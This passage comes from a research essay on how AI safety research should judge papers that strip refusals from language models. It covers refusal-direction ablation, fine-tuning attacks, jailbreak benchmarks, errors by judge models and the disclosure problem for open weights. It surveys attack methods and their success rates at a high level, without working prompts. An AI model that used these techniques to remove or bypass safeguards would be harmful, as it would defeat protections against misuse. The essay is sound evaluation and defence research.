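| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | +16.4 | +17.3 | +14.2 |

The OLMo pair closely matches the developer's account. The two models refused about equally often before removal, and the newer one resisted the direction-based methods much better but had no advantage against the optimised variant. Young mentions more varied refusal openings, as in Labunets' experiment, as a possible cause but did not measure them. The larger Qwen pair is evidence against the developer's account, because the gap between its two models was wider after the optimised variant than after the direction-based methods. The newer model refused an average of roughly 40% of the requests after either kind of removal, while the older one refused about 31% after the direction-based methods and 6% after the optimised variant.

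For the Gemma pair, how well the newer model appeared to resist refusal removal depended on the method. One direction-based method failed on Gemma 4, which still refused 90.1% of the requests, slightly more than the unaltered model. The optimised variant reduced refusals to 0.6%. Someone who had tried only the first method might have concluded that the newer model was immune to refusal removal. The result also depended on the test requests. After direction-based removal, the newer Gemma kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on Young's collection of 200 requests for malicious code, but 7 points less on 772 requests from public collections.

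How much a model refused before removal also matters. The newer Mistral model initially refused 17.9 points more than its predecessor, but the two were almost level after direction-based removal, so the method reduced refusal more in the newer model.

Chance affects these numbers as well, because each method searches partly at random. Young ran each search on the larger models only once but repeated all the searches on the small Qwen pair. The second run changed the remaining refusal by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14-point increase after the optimised variant disappeared. Young estimated from these repeats that a single run's result has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of 9.2 × √2, or about 13 points, so a gap between an older and a newer model has to exceed about 26 points, or two standard deviations,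 to stand out clearly from chance. Only 5 of the 16 gaps in the larger pairs exceeded that threshold.

That estimate assumes that run-to-run variation is the same for large and small models, and at every level of refusal. Young also tried assuming less variation near 0% and 100% refusal. Of the changes in the last two columns of the table, only the OLMo increase after direction-based removal could be distinguished from run-to-run variation under both assumptions, with a 95% interval of roughly 22 to 52 points under the first assumption. The large Qwen and Gemma changes after the optimised variant could not be distinguished under both, and each comes from a single run per model.

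The study therefore cannot rule out a general trend. Averaged over the four larger pairs, newer models kept 12.8 points more refusal after direction-based removal, but the 95% interval runs from 13.9 points less to 39.5 points more. The estimated share of variation between pairs that reflects real differences in the direction-based results ranges from 20% to 80%, depending on the scale and the assumption about chance. The pairs also differ in size and design, so a real difference may not come from better safety training.

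In this study, "harder" also means harder within a fixed amount of searching and a fixed limit on side effects. Young tested eight altered models that others had already published, and four of them refused less than Young's own best version of the same original. One was an altered copy of Olmo-3.1-32B, the model with the clearest resistance to direction-based removal, and it refused 0.7% of the harmful requests.

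## What counts as new knowledge in an attack paper

Young's study used methods of removing refusals that were already public, and only its results were new. By contrast, many of the direction-based methods that Young reviewed are new techniques for getting a result that researchers already expected.

An attack paper can offer a new method, meaning a technique nobody had used for that purpose, or a new finding, meaning a result that gives a well-informed reader reason to change a belief about safeguards. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) offers a new finding without a new method, because it showed that two well-known attacks worked on models with defenses against harmful fine-tuning. A tenth way to suppress the refusal direction in Llama 3 would be a new method but not a new finding, because readers already know that Llama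 3 can lose its refusals.

Machine learning papers tend to advertise their methods. *Automating Ambiguity* looked at this in 2022: *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) examined highly cited papers from the top conferences and found that most emphasise a new method or theoretical result. Very few present a critique of earlier work, or the use of an existing method in a new area, as a selling point. Other sciences may differ. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, sorted claims of novelty in 15,328 papers from *Nature Communications*, and in the reviews of those papers, into theory, method and results. Both authors and reviewers emphasised results. (The sample contains only papers that the journal accepted, so it can't show what reviewers turned away.)

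*What Types of Novelty Are Most Disruptive?* (2023) gives one reason to value new methods. It found that they tend to make a paper more disruptive, meaning roughly that later papers cite it instead of earlier work, while new results had no robust effect. But a method can displace its predecessors only if other people adopt it.

### Rando's argument

Rando, in *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, treats refusal as a security feature and jailbreaks as tools for evaluating it. A jailbreak's value to researchers is therefore what it teaches them about how refusal fails.

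By that standard the early papers were valuable. They showed that rewording a request could defeat a refusal. A 2023 attack called GCG then showed that a string of text found by automatic search on one model could work on others, and further papers used language models to write the attacks. Since then, Rando argues, researchers have turned jailbreaking into a contest like ImageNet, the image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for small gains in accuracy. He wants anyone starting a project to ask whether it will find a new vulnerability, which helps people understand how security fails, or only a better way to exploit an old one. As evidence, he notes that researchers still evaluate robustness with the original GCG rather than its slightly stronger successors.

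That observation is ambiguous, because researchers may stick with GCG to keep their results comparable with everyone else's, and testing a defence with a weak attack can make it look stronger than it is. Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026), in *Claudini*, gave AI agents more than 30 published attack methods and a program for scoring new ones. Against a safety model from OpenAI, the agents' best method succeeded on up to 80% of requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, compared with less than 50% for existing methods. A better attack on a known weakness can evidently change how strong a defence appears. The experiment also supports Rando's case, because if software can produce new attack methods on request, a new method is weaker evidence that anyone has understood something new. Panfilov and colleagues recommend automated attack search as the minimum test for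 any defence. If researchers adopted this, variants would be tools for testing defences, and fewer would need their own paper.

Rando also appeals to the history of computer security. A buffer overflow happens when a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold and overwrites whatever lies next to it. A famous article, "Smashing the Stack for Fun and Profit", explained how an attacker could use this to take control of the program. *Do not write that jailbreak paper* says the contributions that mattered after that were fundamentally new kinds of exploit, such as return-into-libc, in which the attacker reuses code already in memory, and defences such as placing programs at unpredictable memory addresses. It adds that the field did not respond with hundreds of academic papers on more overflow attacks.

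After operating systems began to block the original attack, academics in fact published a series of methods for chaining together fragments of a program's own code, and one of these papers won a student prize at a leading security conference in 2014. Many of the variations defeated a particular defence or removed a requirement, such as having a copy of the target program, so Rando could accept them as new. Much of the other work appeared outside academia. An early return-into-libc attack came out on a mailing list in 1997, much as several variants of refusal-direction ablation have come out in blog posts. The history therefore supports a narrower rule than the essay suggests, which is that a variant is worth a paper when it gets past something that stopped the earlier attack.

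Rando's criteria for a main-conference paper are close to that rule. Such a paper should expose a vulnerability in a model or defence that someone claims is robust, using requests that the developer's own policies prohibit, because other results may not transfer. It should not iterate on a known vulnerability. Role-play and encoded requests are already known to work on models, so another fictional scenario or code adds little. Showing that a small change to an attack defeats a patch for that attack also adds little, since such patches leave the underlying vulnerability in place. He also welcomes work on new threats from new kinds of product, such as agents and models that process images.

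By these criteria, breaking a safeguard built to survive tampering would count as new knowledge, but fine-tuning away the refusals of one more ordinary Llama or Qwen model would not. The ban on iterating needs an exception for cases where a known attack stops working, because researchers can't tell whether the weakness is gone or the attack is just outdated until someone tries a different one. In Young's tests, for example, Gemma 4 withstood one direction-based method but not the newer optimised variant.

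In the version on ICLR Blogposts, Rando responds to three objections that colleagues had raised.

One objection is that researchers judge the impact of their own work badly and tend to believe that their own paper is the one worth writing, so reviewers should help judge it. Rando agrees, but thinks essays like his still encourage reflection, and recommends talking to outside colleagues while planning a project. Those conversations probably won't do much to correct a bias that the colleagues may share. A test that reviewers can apply to the finished paper would be more useful.

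Colleagues also defended incremental work because it brings people and knowledge to the field. Rando largely agrees, but replies that people should choose more promising problems when they can. His reply depends on what researchers would work on instead, a question about crowding out that needs separate evidence. Attack research also has uses that have little to do with novelty, such as warning developers and training people to test models.

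The remaining objection is that systems may be improving. Rando concedes that they have become more robust in practice, but he attributes most of the improvement to closed products with many components and says that every system has still been broken in some way. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that progress had been slow even on "toy" problems, such as resisting tiny changes to an input, and that the move to language models has made things worse. Rando's reply is even stronger for open-weight models, because someone running a private copy doesn't face those extra components.

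### Valuing an attack by what defenders gain

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment*, instead propose valuing an attack by how much safer a model becomes when its developer uses examples of the attack to build a defence. For any set of attacks S, v(S) is the safety of a model defended using examples from S, measured on separate test attacks. The score can also penalise refusals of harmless requests.

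Two attacks may expose the same failure, in which case a defender who has one gains little from the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore divide the credit using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the proceeds of cooperation. Imagine adding the attacks to the defence one at a time, and note how much safety improves when a given attack joins. The Shapley value of that attack is its average improvement over every possible order:

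φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(attacks before i, plus i) − v(attacks before i)]

In an invented example, training on attack A alone cuts harmful answers by 30 percentage points, training on B alone by 28, and training on both by 31. The two attacks can come in only two orders.

| Order | Gain from A | Gain from B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, then B | 30 | 31 − 30 = 1 |
| B, then A | 31 − 28 = 3 | 28 |
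| Average (Shapley value) | 16.5 | 14.5 |

The two Shapley values add up to 31, and B's is almost as large as A's. But if A came out last year and B is under review today, defenders can expect B to give them 1 more point. The Shapley value is a fair way to share credit for a finished collection of attacks, but the relevant number for judging a new paper is the gain over what defenders already have.

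The gain from adding an attack second can also exceed its Shapley value. If two attacks cut harmful answers by 5 points each when used alone and by 30 points when used together, each has a Shapley value of 15, but whichever is added second contributes 25.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether an attack's success rate predicts its value to a defender. They measured how often ten kinds of prompt attack succeeded against an unprotected Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, then built a defence from each kind alone by putting examples into the model's prompt. The ranking of attacks by success rate and the ranking by value to a defender had a correlation of only 0.215, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

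| Attack | Success on the unprotected model | Rank | Safety score of the defence built from it | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimised suffix | 62% | 1 | 0.846 | 7 |
| Refusal suppression | 27% | 2 | 0.904 | 1 |
| Role-play | 0% | 9 | 0.890 | 2 |

Role-play never succeeded as an attack, yet its examples produced the second-best defence. The ranks exaggerate the differences, though, because the best and seventh-best defences are only 0.058 apart. Ten attacks are also too few to estimate a correlation precisely. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about −0.5 to 0.75, so the true relationship could be fairly strong. This comparison also used the value of each attack alone, whereas Zhou and colleagues estimated Shapley values in other experiments.

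They also chose small sets of attacks for defending a Ministral model. The two attacks with the highest success rates scored 0.572, slightly worse than the average of five random choices (0.618) and far below the pair their own method selected (0.854). Choosing by success rate worked much better with four attacks, scoring 0.861 against 0.940 for their method and 0.534 for random choices. In 90 simulated cases, picking attacks by their Shapley values recovered roughly 60% to 70% of the possible improvement over random choice in sets of three or more. Adding whichever attack helped most, given those already chosen, recovered over 80%. As with A and B, the individually best attacks can include several that the model learns the same thing from.

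All of this concerns prompts, and a defence that consists of examples in a prompt is useless against someone who runs an open-weight model privately and can delete them. The closest equivalent for open weights is to simulate safeguard removal during training, as Yu and colleagues did when they trained models to refuse without the refusal direction. This made ablating that direction much less effective on one Llama 3 model, so discovering the direction was very useful to defenders.

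The measure misses other kinds of value. As Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, it suits only defences that change with the attacks a developer selects. Filtering dangerous biology out of pretraining data does not change in this way. An attack that easily recovered the missing knowledge might add nothing as training data, but it could persuade a developer not to release the weights.

### A graded scale

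Rando's question has two possible answers, and many papers on safeguard removal fall somewhere between them. A scale with six grades, from most to least new knowledge, separates them better:

1. A new weakness: a safeguard fails in a way that earlier work gave little reason to expect.
2. An explanation: the paper gives a reason for a known failure and tests a prediction that follows from it.
3. A break of a claimed defence: a safeguard fails under conditions that its designers said it would withstand.
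4. A changed cost: a known attack turns out to need far less money, data or skill than people thought, or far more.
5. Replication on a new model: someone runs a known attack on a model that nobody had tested.
6. A higher score only: a modified attack succeeds more often on a model already known to be vulnerable.

A paper's grade depends on the strongest finding its evidence supports, compared with what was public when the paper appeared. Findings that apply more widely rank higher. A new weakness or a good explanation changes what researchers expect of many models. A broken defence mainly changes what they expect of that defence, and a higher score may affect only one comparison.

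Even that comparison may be unsound. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, point out that papers often compare a new attack with an old one in a single configuration. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that changing the evaluation procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

A paper's grade doesn't measure its general importance or whether publishing it was wise. A government deciding whether to worry about amateurs may learn more from a large drop in the cost of an attack than from an elegant explanation. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) would get the third grade, although its practical lesson is broader. It shows that faulty tests can make safeguards look more durable than they are.

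Here is the scale applied to six papers on safeguard removal.

| Paper | New attack method? | Strongest finding | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The October 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 | Hardly | Ten examples undo much of a model's safety training | New weakness |
| Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | Yes | One direction largely controls refusal in 13 models | Explanation |
| Joad and colleagues, 2026 | No | Different kinds of refusal have different directions but respond to them in much the same way | Explanation |
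| Murphy and colleagues, 2025 | Yes | Near-maximum harmfulness on the main hosted models | Break of a claimed defence (hosted); changed cost (open-weight) |
| *Badllama 3*, 2024 | No | Removal takes minutes on one processor | Changed cost |
| Young, 2026 | No | Newer models are not uniformly harder to strip | Replication |

The October 2023 results fairly clearly count as new knowledge. Fine-tuning was a standard technique, and researchers knew it could make a model forget earlier training, but they had little reason to expect that ten examples could remove a model's safeguards or that harmless data could weaken them. The two other groups that published similar results that month deserve more credit than those that replicated the finding later, because it was not yet established and each group's results made the others' more believable.

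The paper by Arditi and colleagues is harder to classify because it contains both an explanation and a new attack that takes little compute. It gets its grade for the explanation, which its experiments tested directly. The attack succeeded less often than an older prompt attack on a Llama 2 model, so ranking the paper by success rate would have greatly understated its contribution.

Joad and colleagues used essentially the same technique on a wider range of refusals. They also looked for smaller components of the models' internal activity, and found a core that many types of refusal share and specialised components that affect the style of the answer. This helps explain why strengthening different directions has such similar effects. They say their interventions test whether the directions are relevant to refusal, but do not establish that refusal works through them. The paper refines an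 explanation and belongs towards the lower end of that grade.

The paper by Murphy and colleagues gets two grades because it addresses two threat models. Companies such as OpenAI screen fine-tuning jobs and the resulting models, so a severe attack that works on the hosted service defeats a protection people rely on. On a downloaded model, jailbreak-tuning mainly saved the attacker data or computing time. The link the paper found between jailbreak prompts and fine-tuning attacks could have earned the grade for explanation, but there is still little evidence for it.

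*Badllama 3* could also count as a replication, but its main new result was the short computing time. Young's study is also a replication, but it is so unusually informative that the fifth grade seems too low for some of the work in it.

### Whether replication is undervalued

How much a replication teaches depends on how uncertain the result was beforehand. Information theory offers a rough measure, in which an outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of information. Suppose researchers are 95% sure that fine-tuning will strip the refusals from the next Llama model. If it does, they gain 0.07 bits, and if it fails they gain 4.3, so on average the experiment is worth

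0.95 × 0.07 + 0.05 × 4.3 ≈ 0.29 bits

An experiment with even odds is worth 1 bit, more than three times as much. (Bits count surprise and ignore importance, so this only helps to compare experiments on questions that matter about equally.)

The answer to Young's question was much harder to predict than the answer to the Llama one, because Young's concerned a developer's claim that nobody had independently checked. The success of published attacks in general may also be less certain than it appears. Murphy and colleagues cite a 2024 evaluation of 38 jailbreaks, in which only two succeeded meaningfully while keeping the model reasonably capable, and both still reduced its abilities somewhat. Anyone who had trusted the original papers would have learned a lot from that result, though none of the 38 attacks was new.

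Comparisons of existing removal tools can be informative for the same reason. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) tested four tools on 16 models, although not every tool worked with every model and the detailed measurements cover only some of the models. Changes in scores on a test of school mathematics ranged from a gain of 1.5 points to a loss of 18.8, depending on the tool and the model. This variation matters to researchers who experiment on altered models, because a damaged model may behave differently for reasons unrelated to refusal. The same results would also help an attacker choose a tool.

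The rules of the main conferences allow such work. The reviewing guidelines of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, say that originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method" and that new insight from evaluating existing methods is equally valuable. Negative results have a separate category with stricter conditions: they must be surprising, contradict a popular belief and come with a deeper analysis.

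Those conditions make sense for a single paper, but they make its acceptance depend on a result the researcher can't choose. Suppose a team tests whether a known attack still works on five new models. If it works on all five, reviewers may see no new insight. If it fails on two, the team may have to explain why before reviewers count the failure as new knowledge, and that could take far longer than the test. Reviewers could avoid this problem by judging how uncertain the answer was before the experiment.

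Replication therefore seems undervalued where the outcome is in real doubt, especially when only the inventor of an attack or defence has tested it. But showing that another model with ordinary refusal training can lose its refusals seldom needs a paper. Hossain and colleagues, who describe "a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" in research on tamper resistance, ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models within one framework. Other researchers can add models and attacks to it, so a routine result can go there as a row in a table, where it is also easier to compare with other results.

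## Whether a higher success rate shows a better attack

A variant in the lowest of the six grades offers only a higher attack success rate. To calculate that rate, a researcher must choose the requests, the number of attempts at each, how the model samples its answers, who or what judges them, and what counts as success. Any of these choices can move the result by more than the 5 points in Rando's sketch of a typical variant. Much of the evidence comes from prompting attacks, so only part of it applies to safeguard removal.

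### Five points on 100 requests

Suppose an old attack succeeds on 80 of 100 requests, and a new one succeeds on 85 of another 100 drawn independently from the same source. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary if someone repeated the test with fresh requests, is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 100 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 100) ≈ 0.054

or 5.4 percentage points. The gap is smaller than its own standard error. A 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 points in the old attack's favour to 15.5 in the new one's, so the test can't show which is better.

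The standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. With 400 requests per attack, it would be 2.7 points, so a 5-point gap would still fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point gap, a researcher would need about 900 requests per attack. Common collections of harmful requests contain only 100 to 500, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025), and some papers use as few as 40.

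Running both attacks on the same requests can be a cheaper solution. A paired test then ignores the requests on which both attacks succeed or both fail, and looks only at those where they differ. Totals of 80 and 85 can come about in very different ways:

| Only the new attack succeeds | Only the old attack succeeds | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a split this uneven if the attacks are equally good |
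| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 requests | 0 requests | 2.2 points | 6% |
| 15 requests | 10 requests | 5.0 points | 42% |

If the pattern in the top row held over 500 requests, the split would be 25 to 0, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. Pairing hardly helps in the bottom row. A reader who has only the two totals can't tell these cases apart, so papers need to publish the result for each request.

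Reporting only the best of several runs can make a new attack look better than an old one when it isn't. Suppose both have a true success rate of 80%. If the new attack's inventor runs it five times, each time on 100 fresh requests, and reports only the best run, that run will have 84 or 85 successes on average.

### Which requests, and how many attempts

Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreakRadar*, a paper at the ACL conference, compared 17 jailbreak attacks on nine models, using 160 questions in 16 categories. (A few of the attacks need access to a model's internals, so they ran only on the five models that allowed this.) The researchers then added eight defences, mostly filters that screen what goes into or comes out of the model. These are the average success rates for four of the attacks:

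| Attack | How it finds a prompt | No added defence | All eight defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAA | Starts from a prompt written by a person | 87% | 0% |
| TAP | Another language model revises the prompt | 65% | 19% |
| PAIR | Another language model revises the prompt | 64% | 16% |
| DrAttack | Disguises the request with harmless-looking wording | 63% | 36% |

The attack with the highest success rate was useless once the defences were in place. Chu and colleagues explain that prompts built from a few well-known templates resemble one another, which makes them easy to filter. More than 200 jailbreak attacks already existed, and Chu and colleagues hoped their results would help researchers avoid incremental work, for instance by giving template-based attacks a lower priority.

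Their results also depended heavily on the questions. Without any attack, the models complied with 42% of the questions on average, ranging from 3% for illegal activities to 94% for a category about disclosing the use of AI. On Llama 3.1, the attacks succeeded 26% of the time on average, compared with 39% for the same questions asked plainly.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that many of the questions were harmless. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten questions about political activities, they thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's rules if a model answered it. An attack that "succeeds" on harmless questions has not defeated a safeguard, but including more of these questions raises its overall success rate.

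The number of attempts can matter even more. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a new attack scored 89% and the older GCG scored 31%. But the new attack had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while GCG had one. If a single attempt has probability p of succeeding, the probability of at least one success in k independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1% and k = 392, this comes to 98%. Under that rule, almost any attack will look powerful, and so will repeating the plain question without an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model each of Chu's plain questions 50 times, with settings that made its answers more varied. For 83% of the questions, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88% on the same model. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable, but anyone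 proposing an elaborate attack that needs many attempts should first show that it works better than repeating the plain question.

Counting an attack as successful if any of many attempts works is a reasonable way to measure the risk from a patient attacker, especially one with a private copy of the model. But it is misleading to compare two attacks this way if one gets more attempts than the other.

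Small technical choices add further noise. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against one Llama 3.1 model in several reasonable setups, varying details such as the prompt format and the numerical precision of the weights. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the developer's default instructions lowered it to 47%.

### Errors by judge models

A judge model can miss harmful answers, and it can flag harmless ones. If the true success rate is α, then on average a researcher will measure

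(share of harmful answers flagged) × α + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate on two models and still make one look much safer. In a case like theirs, an attack truly succeeds half the time against each model, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. With the first model, it flags 90% of harmful answers and 30% of harmless ones, so the measured success rate is 60%. With the second, it flags 76% and 16%, so the measured rate is 46%. The same can happen with two attacks on one model if they change its writing style in different ways.

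Beyer and colleagues found that a comparison of OpenAI's o1 with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests gave different results depending on who judged the answers. An automated judge rated 87.5% of o1's answers safe and 78.9% of Claude's, a difference that chance would rarely produce (p ≈ 0.004). When people checked the answers, the figures were 92% and 90%, a difference that chance could easily explain (p ≈ 0.38). Beyer and colleagues also ran two widely used automated judges on about 5.3 million answers. The attack success rates measured by the two judges differed by up to 25 percentage points for particular attacks and up to 24 for particular models.

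False alarms also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 98% chance of flagging at least one of 392 harmless answers. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated 6,642 answers that a judge model had flagged as harmful, drawn from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. The raters agreed with the judge in only 22% of cases. In one comparison, an attack that tries thousands of variations on a request had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

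Four other judge models did little better than chance on a balanced selection of these answers. The paper takes its title from this result, which overstates how bad judges are in general because the selection contains none of the plain refusals that the first judge had correctly labelled safe. The 22% figure matters more for success rates, since an attack's score counts only flagged answers.

Judges can also be inconsistent. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), of Qualcomm, argue that success rates are unstable and can't be compared across papers. Their first example is a method with a published success rate of 80%. They report that a prompt they produced with it worked in only 5 of 10 attempts. The example is weak because the 80% came from a different model and measured the share of requests the attack could succeed on, while the 5 of 10 measured how reliably one prompt worked.

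Their experiments are more informative. They tested four prompting attacks on five open-weight models, and counted a success only if the judge gave the same harmful verdict ten times in a row. Success rates were 12 to 24 percentage points lower than with a single verdict. Randomness in the judge's verdicts caused the entire drop, which disappeared when they removed it.

Monteuuis and colleagues conclude that relying on a single verdict inflates success rates. But requiring ten out of ten verdicts is also a stricter definition of success. An answer that the judge flags 90% of the time will be flagged ten times in a row only 35% of the time, and it may well be harmful. The order of the main attacks stayed the same under both rules, which suggests that rankings within one carefully run study are more trustworthy than the percentages. Part of the study used only ten requests, so a single changed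 verdict moved the rate there by 10 points.

### Answers that are no use to anyone

An attacker who gets past a refusal may still get nothing useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly et al., 2024) criticized early tests for missing this. Those tests often searched an answer for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without them as a success, even if it was vague or nonsensical. The paper's StrongREJECT benchmark gives a refusal zero and scores other answers on how specific and convincing they are.

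This is a better definition of success, but it still needs a reliable judge. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, human raters rejected most of the answers that a StrongREJECT model had flagged as harmful. The raters themselves were marking compliance, so convincing instructions that would fail in practice could still count as harmful.

Researchers can't easily check whether weapon-making instructions work, so Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, trained models to refuse harmless questions with known answers, in subjects such as maths and biology, and then tried to get past those refusals. All eight jailbreaks they tested made the answers less accurate. In maths, accuracy fell by as much as 92%, even though every attack got past the refusals.

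That loss has since shrunk. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports tests of 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, again using harmless biology questions as a stand-in. More capable models lost less accuracy, and Opus 4.6 lost very little under nearly all the attacks when it could reason at length. Losses tended to persist on tasks that need a lot of reasoning. The paper recommends testing the particular combination of model, attack and task before assuming that a jailbroken model is less dangerous.

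When an attack alters the weights, how much ability the model loses depends on the method, as the 2025 comparison of refusal-direction tools showed. An attack that removes slightly more refusals but lowers the model's school maths score by nearly 19 points, as one of those tools did in the worst case, is probably a worse attack. TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, avoids this problem by setting a limit on lost ability before comparing success rates.

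### What carries over to changed weights

Chouldechova and colleagues left attacks on weights out of their analysis because these need a different experimental setup. The main statistical difference is that a prompting attack often searches for a new prompt for each request, while one run of safeguard removal produces one altered model, which then answers all of them. A lucky run raises the whole score, and testing more requests doesn't average that out. The standard error of one attack's success rate is then roughly

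√(s² / r + p(1 − p) / n)

where s is the standard deviation between runs, r the number of runs, p the success rate and n the number of requests. Young's repeated searches on two small Qwen models gave an s of 9.2 points. With that value and a success rate of 80%, one run tested on 1,000 requests has a standard error of 9.3 points. Five runs tested on the same 200 requests produce just as many answers to judge, but the standard error is only about 5.0. Stripping a small model can take minutes, so there is little excuse for relying on a single run.

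The results of fine-tuning on harmless data also vary between runs. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the same training five times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a computer's random choices. In the most extreme case, the models complied with from 73% to 82% of 440 unsafe requests. Someone who ran each of two methods only once could easily mistake a difference of that size for an improvement.

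Judge errors also carry over into the success rate. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Qwen model with 4 billion weights rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in measured harmfulness after it was trained to answer multiple-choice science questions. But models trained this way had also begun answering safety questions with single letters, and the judge mistook this lost ability for lost safety by flagging many of the meaningless answers as unsafe.

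The results also depended on the test. After training on school maths, a Llama model was safer than the original on one collection of harmful requests and less safe on another. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always checking whether a model's answers are coherent before interpreting its safety score. Both studies concern accidental damage. A model trained to comply with harmful requests will more often write fluent answers, but refusal-direction ablation can also make a model incoherent, so the same check is needed after ablation.

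Other findings about prompting don't apply to removing safeguards from open-weight models. Results with added filters are irrelevant to someone running a private copy, as are limits on the number of attempts. But a fair comparison of two methods still has to give both the same amount of data and computing time.

This noise doesn't cast doubt on the basic finding that fine-tuning removes safeguards. Lermen and colleagues removed almost every refusal, which no plausible judge error or unlucky run could explain. Fraser and colleagues found a substantial increase in harmful compliance for every combination of model and training data, despite the variation between runs. Beyer and colleagues acknowledge that a small sample is enough when the effect is large.

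Success rates leave little room to compare one variant with another on ordinary open-weight models. In 2023, Yang and colleagues' altered models already gave prohibited answers to at least 98% of 200 test questions, so a later method can gain at most four answers on such a test. It would have to be better in some other way, such as needing less data or doing less damage to the model's abilities.

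### Simpler tests, and what they might miss

*Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving up some realism for results that researchers can check. Most evaluations combine a disputed idea of harm, an imperfect attack and an unreliable judge, so it is hard to tell which of them caused a change in the score. The paper therefore suggests studying parts of the problem separately.

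One of their examples is a model trained to withhold a secret key unless the user enters a particular text. The attack either extracts the key or fails, so no judge model is needed. Another is a test of only whether a model will use slurs, which a simple program can detect. They also want academics to work mainly on open models, with shared software and public leaderboards, and to care less about breaking the newest commercial product. *The Jailbreak Tax* takes a similar approach to scoring by using maths questions, whose answers anyone can check.

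Schwinn and colleagues themselves raise the main objection, that progress on a simplified task may not protect against real attackers. Image classifiers trained to withstand tiny changes to individual pixels could still fail when the colours changed. People discovered that putting a harmful request in the past tense defeated many leading language models, a weakness that automated attacks had not revealed. Real attackers also have to get past filters and account monitoring, which a test of the model alone leaves out.

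That last point matters little for open-weight models, because testing the model alone is closer to the real threat than it is for a commercial chatbot. The rest of the objection still applies. A developer could build a safeguard that protects a secret key very well but dangerous biology badly, especially if the leaderboard measures protection of the key. Extracting a hidden key is also more like breaking a refusal than like teaching a model something its developer filtered out of the training data.

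Simple tests are best suited to the usual question about a variant, whether it beats the original method, because the task is the same for both and anyone can verify the result. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know what an attacker could do with it, and finding that out requires realistic requests and experts who can check the answers.

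## What publication costs when released weights cannot be patched

Attackers can read attack papers too. In computer security, researchers usually limit the damage by reporting a flaw privately to the software's maker, then publishing after the maker has written a fix and users have installed it. Only part of this routine works for a safeguard in weights that people have already downloaded.

| Step | Flaw in ordinary software | Weakness in a downloaded model's safeguard |
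| --- | --- | --- |
| Private report | Gives the maker a head start | Gives the developer a head start on its next model |
| Fix | Often takes only weeks | May be possible in the next model |
| Installation | Often automatic | Up to whoever holds the copy |
| Publication | Comes when most users have the fix | Comes while every old copy is still exposed |

The routine fails when the patch has to be installed. Software users install patches because patches protect them, but a criminal would have to install a stronger safeguard on their own copy of a model, and has no reason to. According to AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, a developer who releases weights permanently loses options including improving safeguards as weaknesses emerge. Delaying publication doesn't solve this, because the old copy never becomes safe. At best, it becomes less attractive as better models appear.

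Accidental damage is closer to the software case, because people who weaken a model's refusals by mistake have good reason to adopt a published fix.

A private warning is still useful before a developer's next release. For example, Yu and colleagues trained models to refuse even when the refusal direction is removed. Their method came too late for copies already released, but developers could use it in later models.

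Developers can also warn defenders before releasing a model's weights. The Chinese company Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities and at first gave only selected security partners access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai released the weights after two weeks of evaluation with those partners. Although nobody can patch downloaded copies of the model, software makers can still patch the programs it might attack, and early access gives defenders some time to start.

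### When publishing favours defenders

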